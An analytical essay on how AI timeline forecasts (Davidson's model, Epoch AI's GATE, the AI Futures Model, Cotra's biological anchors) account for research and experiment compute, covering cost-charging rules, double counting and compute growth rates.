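Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Experiment throughput depends on coding labor and compute. *β* has the same role as *φ* in GATE. Automated coding gets experiments running sooner, but it helps less and less once the company is short of chips. Better taste can still help then because it gets more out of each experiment.

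The group's earlier model, from April 2025, counted only labor. Adding experiment compute delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year, as part of a five-year shift from January 2027 to December 2031 with median settings. Another two years of that shift came from a lower estimate of the effect of early automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. If AI doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever in the old model, while in the new one the rate doubles at first and then falls as *S* rises. In January 2026 the group corrected an error in these comparisons, which changed the dates slightly and made the later stages slightly slower.

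### Who gets the chips and who owns the results

Davidson starts from all the world's AI chips. In his model, companies begin to invest much faster once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The largest training run's share of the chips then triples each year until it reaches a cap of about a tenth. AI systems doing software research can use up to about a fifth of the chips.

In GATE, an imaginary planner acts for the whole economy and divides compute between training and inference. Experiments never compete with training for chips in the model, although they probably used most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. GATE adds each year's training compute to a running total, which amounts to assuming that old training is perfectly reused. Epoch AI justifies this with Barnett's argument that the latest training uses far more compute than all earlier training.

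The AI Futures Project follows one leading company, which needs chips for training, for experiments and for AI systems that do research.

| Model | Uses of compute | What produces progress | Where the result goes | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Largest training run, experiments, running AI systems | Cumulative work by people and AI, limited by experiment compute | Software efficiency, which multiplies physical compute | The whole field |
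| GATE | Training and inference | Research spending in dollars | Software efficiency, which applies to all existing chips | The whole economy |
| AI Futures Model | Training, experiments, running AI researchers | Research taste × experiment throughput | The project's software efficiency | One leading project |

Estimates of progress can differ greatly depending on whether a model counts the research of the whole field or of one company. Suppose five companies have each done the same amount of research, without duplicating one another's work. If they share everything, each can draw on five times as much research as it did alone. By Davidson's rule, its software is 5^1.25, or about 7.5, times as efficient as it would be if all five kept their results secret. A whole-field model therefore overestimates progress when companies keep secrets, and a model of one company can leave out what that company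 learns from others.

GATE has an optional setting in which the planner undervalues research whose benefits go to others and so spends too little on it. This changes how much research takes place, but everyone still has access to the results.

### Whether experiments must grow with training runs

Models that count experiments as an input can still differ on how large those experiments must be. Suppose a company's research compute is ten times that of its final training run. It can run 100 experiments that each use a tenth as much compute as the final run. If the final run grows fivefold and research compute stays the same, the company can run only 20 experiments at that relative size. But if experiments of the old size are still informative, it can keep running 100. Forecasters who think experiments must grow with the final run therefore expect research compute to limit progress much more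 than those who think experiments can stay the same size.

The limit also depends on how well labor can make up for missing experiments. In Tadepalli's model, where progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, a hundredfold increase in labor alone makes progress 12.6 times as fast, and there is no upper limit. Davidson uses a kind of formula in which the scarce input matters more. A simple version, with equal weights for labor *L* and experiment compute *K*, is

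research output = (½*L*^(−0.5) + ½*K*^(−0.5))^(−2).

If *L* and *K* both start at 1, a hundredfold increase in *L* raises output only 3.3-fold, and no amount of labor can raise it more than fourfold. This result depends on the weights, which nobody has measured well, and the equal weights used here are invented. The exponents come from Davidson's best guess about how easily tasks substitute for one another in the economy. For hardware research, where equipment is the scarce input, his "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labor would speed up progress about 100-fold.

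Some improvements work better at larger scale, which is some evidence that large runs are important. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This figure is a supposition, but a slowdown of that size would greatly affect whether AI could improve its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

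Whether software progress accelerates depends on a parameter called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. With an *r* of 1.25, doubling the research makes software 2.4 times as efficient, so the number of AI researchers more than doubles and progress accelerates. If *r* is halved to 0.625, software becomes only 1.5 times as efficient and progress slows down. Forethought accepts that such a reduction could prevent an acceleration, and that past progress needed exponentially growing compute for experiments, though researchers could reuse the same data in many experiments.

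The main counterargument is historical. At the rates given earlier, training runs grow fivefold a year while the computing power of new chips worldwide grows 2.5-fold, so the number of frontier-sized experiments those chips could support halves every year. If progress depended on that number, it should have slowed sharply over the past decade, but people who make this argument see no such slowdown.

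That argument is weaker for a single company, because the leading companies have taken a growing share of the chips. A company that once trained a model for $1 million could run 500 experiments, each costing a thousandth as much, for $500,000. If it now spends $100 million on a model, 500 experiments at the same relative scale cost $50 million. It can still afford them if its research budget has grown as fast as its training budget.

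Some forecasters believe that companies have increased their largest runs faster than their total compute, which would leave less room for large experiments. The OpenAI estimates provide only a rough check on this. GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million, or 8% of the company's R&D compute spending in 2024, so OpenAI still had room for many large experiments. But a total for research doesn't show whether a company ran a few big experiments or thousands of small ones.

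The historical record is therefore stronger evidence that research doesn't need a fixed number of frontier-sized experiments than that compute is unimportant, because compute grew throughout the period. Small runs can settle many questions, as the tuning experiments for GPT-3 did, but changes that matter only at large scale still need larger tests.

A company short of compute for experiments could also move chips from serving customers to R&D. R&D already accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so moving all the rest would increase R&D compute by only two thirds. At OpenAI, with an even split, R&D compute would double. Either company would lose its revenue from customers and could make the change only once. Growth in total compute matters more over several years.

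### How the anchors forecast underestimated progress

Forecasting models need a realistic rate of progress, however they represent research. In his 2026 review of the anchors forecast on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander identifies the assumed rate as the forecast's biggest error, drawing on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson both assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's threefold estimate amounts to 200%.

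The two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. The updated figure is 10.7-fold, from 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Their forecast included 30% a year for algorithms, which implies that physical compute would grow about 2.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Much of the rest may come from the growing length of training runs, which both forecasters ignored.

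Cotra had based her estimate mainly on image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimize directly for a system nobody has built. Her caution explains only part of the error, since even halving every 16 months is only a 68% improvement a year. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

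If a forecast assumes software efficiency grows 30% a year and it actually grows 200%, software will be 2.3 times as efficient as forecast after one year and about 12 times after three. The three-year error is larger than the roughly tenfold difference between OpenAI's total R&D compute and the compute used for its final training runs. So for a forecast several years ahead, a wrong rate of progress can matter more than leaving research out of the compute requirement.

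Davidson made this error even though he treated research as an input, because he fitted his equation to an assumed doubling time of two and a half years. He knew that most measurements in particular fields suggested one to two years, and he estimated that a faster rate would bring his forecast forward by two to five years. Crox found that the same model predicts AGI in 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's figures for all the trends. The AI Futures Project also reports that updated versions give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE starts with a doubling every year, which is closer to the data but still below threefold a year.

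The equation is more useful than a fixed trend for estimating what happens when research spending grows faster or slower. In Davidson's model, software improves 31% a year if cumulative research spending grows 25% a year, but only 12.5% if that spending grows 10%. A fixed trend gives the same rate of improvement in both cases.

Forethought considers it plausible that much of the gain measured by the 200% figure comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Companies can improve data by filtering out bad examples or paying experts for good ones, but this gets harder once the data are as good as the best experts can produce. If some improvements work only at large scale, part of the gain depends on training runs continuing to grow. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE's single measure of software efficiency doesn't capture such differences between scales.

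### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A steady trend can break quickly, as it did in the OpenAI data that METR analyzed in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and their coauthor fitted two straight lines to the loss of models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The lines meet in February 2026, when the loss began to fall about seven times as fast. Over nine months, the old line predicts a drop in loss of 0.017, and the new line predicts a drop of 0.117.

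Pachocki argues that progress in predicting text underlies most of what AI models can do. If so, a break of this size is a serious problem for forecasters who treat research as a steady trend. Their conclusion should depend on its cause. If AI systems had started to make research much faster, the forecast would need to include that feedback, as Davidson and the AI Futures Project do, and progress might accelerate further.

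*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the LessWrong forum, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a new model, Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. By this account, OpenAI solved its scaling problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then trained one or more larger models in quick succession. gw treats this as the default explanation, which any alternative must improve on. It fits the timing well, but it relies on outside estimates of OpenAI's training runs.

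Loss is also an incomplete measure of software progress because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

The reverse may have happened in 2026. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report from Techkoll, says that two broad capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Their note presents this as a hypothesis and received less review than METR's usual reports.

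If gw's explanation is right, extending the new line would be as misleading as extending the old one, because a company can release two years of stored research only once. All three models would also leave out the delay, because their equations add research results to software efficiency as soon as researchers produce them. In GATE, an improvement immediately applies to every chip in the economy. To represent what may have happened at OpenAI, a forecaster would need to track unused research separately and add it to software efficiency only when the company trains a new base model.

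## Whether to charge the first system, the field or neither

If OpenAI did save up two years of research and apply it in 2026, it used the compute for that research long before the models that benefited from it existed. A forecaster could charge such compute to the first transformative system, spread it over the whole field, or leave it out. These three rules give enormously different totals, but they conflict less than they seem to because each suits a different question about cost.

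### The biggest run, the total and the money

Someone who asks what the first transformative system will cost may want to know any of three things:

- How large does the biggest training run have to be?
- How much do people still have to spend in total before the system exists?
- Who can finance it?

Suppose the final run costs $10 billion and the remaining research costs $40 billion. Ten companies could divide the research evenly and publish everything, or each could do all of it in secret.

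| | Shared research | Secret research |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest run | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total for all companies before the first system | $50 billion | up to $410 billion |
| Needed by the company that gets there first | $14 billion | $50 billion |

Secrecy doesn't change the size of the training run, but it makes the total up to eight times as large and more than triples what the first company needs. The $410 billion total is an upper limit because the slower companies may not have finished their research by the time the first one trains its system.

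The size of a run can be measured in FLOP, but the other two questions are about money, and compute is only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, with compute for experiments included in the total.

### Charging the first system

The argument for this rule has four steps:

1. Nobody can train the first transformative system until someone has found a recipe that works and, if it is a derived model, trained its base.
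2. Finding a recipe takes experiments, which use compute.
3. The first system therefore can't exist until someone has spent that compute.
4. So the compute requirement should include it.

Denain and Wu similarly point out that people who discuss the cost of a current frontier model often mean the final training run, although developing the model costs much more. They don't say how to forecast transformative AI.

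The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth sets no starting point for the count. The recipe will probably draw on the Transformer, the networks before it, and decades of earlier experiments. Without a cutoff, the total includes much work that nobody has to repeat.

A defender of the rule can reply that the count should start on the date of the forecast. The total then covers only the remaining research and any base model that people still have to train. This amount is definite, though hard to estimate, and it answers the question about total spending. One company wouldn't necessarily have to pay for all of it.

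The same cutoff applies to evolution. If developers must redo all of evolution's search, as the evolution anchor assumes, the 10⁴¹ FLOP count toward the requirement because that work is still to be done. If they can find an equally good way of learning with less search, only their own search counts. Animals' past computation is relevant only as evidence of how hard the search is.

### Charging the field

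The argument for charging the field is that many companies pay for experiments, partly with income from products that are far from transformative. The results spread to competitors and go into many later models. If the cost of research should be divided among the models that use it, the first transformative system should be charged only a share.

Patterson and colleagues made a related point, though not in a forecast, when they objected to counting a whole architecture search in every model's emissions. Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model don't divide research among the systems that use it.

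The main objection is that a share of the compute may not be enough to build anything, as in the five-model example. The shared run has to happen before the later models exist, so none of its chips can come from them.

Still, part of the discount is real. In the ten-company example, the first company needs $14 billion instead of $50 billion because the other nine have already done most of the research and let it use the results. Dividing the bill among future models, by contrast, does not reduce what the first developer has to pay.

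Future models can also help because investors may put up money now in return for a share of later profits. Suppose a project costs $500 billion, including $100 billion for the final run. If the developer expects each product based on the system to earn $60 billion above its own costs, nine products would cover the project. If investors think the project has only a 20% chance of success, they would want about 42 such products. More products make it easier to raise the $500 billion, but they don't reduce the $100 billion cost of the final run.

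Cotra told Filan that a better forecast of spending would examine these incentives in more detail, including how much of the profit a company could keep, where it could borrow, and how much of the benefit would go to the rest of society. In her own estimate, she assumes that developers believe they have a good chance of building an extraordinarily powerful system. Raising the starting budget in her model from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%.

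The effect is larger over several decades. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks, in which 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' predictions into Cotra's model without changing its compute requirement. The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The biggest reason was that the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected it to double every 2.5 years.

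The spread of results can also make the first system harder to finance. A competitor that copies the result with much less research could charge lower prices and take many of the customers the first developer expected. Shared results therefore reduce the field's costs but weaken a company's reason to go first. A government might still pay, and some of the tournament's forecasters cited a national or international project as a reason to expect higher spending.

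### Leaving the costs out

The third rule treats past and future research differently:

1. Nobody can get back what they have already spent, so past research makes no difference to whether a developer can afford the next run.
2. Future research will make training more efficient, which a forecast represents as a compute requirement that falls every year.
3. Adding past research to the requirement is therefore irrelevant, and adding future research counts it twice.

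This works well for estimating the size of the biggest run. But future experiments need chips too, and a company can't use those chips for a final run at the same time. Cotra allowed for this by subtracting the project's research from its budget.

It is less certain that the requirement will keep falling at the same rate, since this depends on people continuing to pay for research. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who studied the reuse of old models.)

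The compute needed to develop each such innovation doubles every year, which is slower than the fivefold yearly growth of training runs. If a company needs the same number of these innovations every year, and developing them now takes nine times as much compute as its final training run, the ratio will drop to about 0.6 in three years. But if budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, by 1.49-fold a year, the innovations would soon require more compute than the company could buy. Algorithmic progress would then have to slow down unless researchers managed with less compute. They might, because the doubling could be partly due to researchers using more compute as more became available.

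Leaving research out also assumes that no essential discovery is missing. Cotra told Filan that her whole analysis assumes that if researchers suddenly had some amount of computation within the biological range, they could work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. Someone who gives this assumption only a 10% probability can't get more than a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from her model.

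Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was among the skeptics. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a paradigm change that forecasters couldn't model as steady algorithmic progress, and compared it to the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. Scott Alexander replied in 2026 that no such change had happened and that progress had been mostly smooth. This supports the rule for the period so far. If a missing discovery turns out to be necessary, charging the first system for the compute needed to find it wouldn't improve the predicted date, because nobody knows how much that would be.

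### Counting the same research twice

An example shows how double counting affects a forecast. Suppose a transformative system needs a final run of 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, and the largest run anyone can afford is 10²⁷. Affordable compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, for a combined growth of 10.7-fold. Research takes nine times as much compute as the final run. The forecaster can include algorithmic progress or not, and can add research to the requirement or not:

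| Does the requirement fall each year? | Is research added to it? | Years until the run is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.9 |
| No | No | 5.4 |
| No | Yes | 7.2 |

The 2.9-year forecast already includes research, since efficiency can triple each year only if people keep running experiments, and it takes nearly three years of them to lower the requirement enough. The 3.9-year forecast is a year longer because the developer also has to pay for those experiments from the budget for its final run. The 5.4-year forecast leaves out the benefit of research, and the 7.2-year forecast includes the cost of research but no improvement from it.

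It is sometimes right to count both the compute used for research and the improvement the research brings. A company planning a whole project should count both, because it has to run the experiments and will train its model with the better methods they produce. But it must then compare the total with a budget that covers research as well as the final run.

### Comparing a total cost with part of a budget

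The second error is to put research on only one side of the comparison. Suppose the total cost is *k* times the cost of the final run, and affordable compute grows by a factor *g* each year. A forecaster who compares the total with a budget for final runs alone has to wait until that budget has grown by an extra factor of *k*. If this takes *t* years, then

*g*^*t* = *k*, so *t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

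For a tenfold mismatch and 3.6-fold growth, the delay is 2.303/1.281, or about 1.8 years. The table gives the delay in years for other cases. The first two rows use the updated growth rates from Astral Codex Ten, and the last two use rates from Epoch AI's 2023 report on reusing old models.

| What grows | *g* | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable compute | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
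| Affordable compute and algorithmic efficiency | 10.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Hardware efficiency only | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Hardware and algorithmic efficiency | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The 10.7-fold rate is the right one for a forecast in which algorithms also improve, so at recent growth rates even a tenfold mismatch causes a delay of only about a year. The delay is much longer in forecasts of slow growth. The superforecasters' predictions for spending and chip prices imply that affordable compute grows about 1.29-fold a year, which makes the delay about nine years. Including their prediction for algorithms reduces it to 3.4 years. The superforecasters may have been too pessimistic, since Hadshar reports that their prediction of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 had already proved wrong in 2023.

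Comparing the cost of a final run with everything a company could spend is the opposite mismatch, and it makes the forecast too early by the same amount. Cotra avoided it in her estimate for 2040. According to Hadshar's summary, she observed that the largest technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion and might borrow 10% to 50% of that for a transformative project. Together with their cash, this suggested a project budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars. After allowing for research and other costs, she set the budget for the run itself at $100 billion. Using a project budget of $500 billion for the run would have made the date 1.3 years too early at 3.6-fold growth.

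If both sides include research in the same ratio, it cancels out. Let *R* be the cost of the final run and *F* the budget for it. When both the total cost and the total budget are *k* times as large, the project is affordable if

*kR* ≤ *kF*, which is the same as *R* ≤ *F*.

A forecaster can therefore leave research out of both the cost and the spending limit without changing the date. Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs did this when it compared the cost of final runs with a limit of 1% of US output, because Cotra had set that limit for the final run rather than the whole project.

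The cancellation is exact only if the ratios match. If the budget assumes that a project uses twice as much compute as its final run, but the project really uses ten times as much, a fivefold mismatch remains. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that makes the forecast 1.3 years too early.

The assumed growth rate also matters. In the same study, extending the past trend for all AI systems would take the most expensive run past the 1% limit in 2032, eight years earlier than the best guess, which assumed slower growth. That difference is larger than the effect of a tenfold mismatch in every case in the table except the one with the slowest growth.

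### A transformative system made by cheap fine-tuning

The three rules are harder to apply when most of a system's compute went into a model that already existed. Suppose a company trains a base model with 10²⁷ FLOP for ordinary commercial purposes. A year later, someone discovers how to turn it into a transformative system by fine-tuning it with 10²⁵ FLOP.

Once the base model exists, the compute used to train it has already been spent. The remaining compute is 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest run still to come, plus the experiments needed to find the fine-tuning method. Thousands of companies may be able to afford this if the base model is open, but if it is closed, only its owner and those the owner permits can fine-tune it, however much money others have.

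If the base hasn't been trained yet, someone still has to train it, so the biggest run takes 10²⁷ FLOP. A forecast that counts only the fine-tuning compute would be too low by a factor of about 100, which at 3.6-fold annual growth makes the date about 3.6 years too early. The right answer therefore depends on whether the forecaster predicts before or after the base is trained, even though the system and its history are the same.

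The project also needs a different kind of budget. Cotra's spending forecast assumes that developers know they have a good chance of building something extraordinary, but these developers didn't know that when they trained the base. They had to justify 10²⁷ FLOP by the sales they expected from ordinary products, which would probably support a smaller budget than a deliberate attempt at transformative AI. Sharing a base can still help bring a transformative system closer, because expected sales of many derived models could make the base worth training early.

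When the date arrives, compute may no longer be the constraint on developers. They could have afforded 10²⁵ FLOP long before but lacked the method. A forecast based on affordable compute can estimate when the base model becomes possible, but not how long it will then take to find the right fine-tuning.

Distillation raises the same problem. In an article on compute-based policies, Epoch AI describes DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher BERT's abilities with 3% of the compute, and points out that policies typically count only the student's training. If compute grew 3.6-fold a year, a forecast that did the same would put the first model with such abilities about 2.7 years too early, because the teacher had to be trained first.

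### Many models that are transformative only together

Cotra's definition of transformative AI also allows for a set of programs. If the economy changes only when many specialized models are in use, the compute for all of them counts toward the requirement. This differs from the five-model example, in which the first model works without the other four.

Suppose the change takes 1,000 models, each with 10²⁵ FLOP of specialized training on top of a base that takes 10²⁷. They could all share one base, or each could need its own:

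| | One shared base | 1,000 separate bases |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest base run | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Total for all models | 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.01 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The biggest run is the same size whether or not the models share a base, but separate bases make total training compute about 92 times as large. If companies together have 10²⁸ FLOP available for training in the first year, and this grows 2.5-fold a year, they reach the total for a shared base early in the second year and the total for separate bases during the sixth. The transformation requires all 1,000 models, so sharing a base reduces the compute needed before it can happen and brings the date forward by about four years.

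Specialized models that share a base are easier to finance than a single system of the same total cost. Each model can earn money as soon as it is finished, and different companies can pay for different models, so nobody has to raise the whole amount at once. One company still needs enough chips and money for the shared base. Charging research to the field is fairly easy in this case, because the forecaster is already adding up what the whole field needs and can compare that total with what the field can afford. The field's budget then has to cover the research too.

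The size of the largest training run would be a poor guide to when transformative AI arrives. One argument in the superforecasting tournament was that AI might become modular, with many small training runs producing parts that work together. The forecasters gave this as a reason to expect less spending on the largest run, even if total spending on AI rose a great deal. In that case, someone waiting for one run to reach the compute requirement of a single transformative model might still be waiting after the economy had changed.
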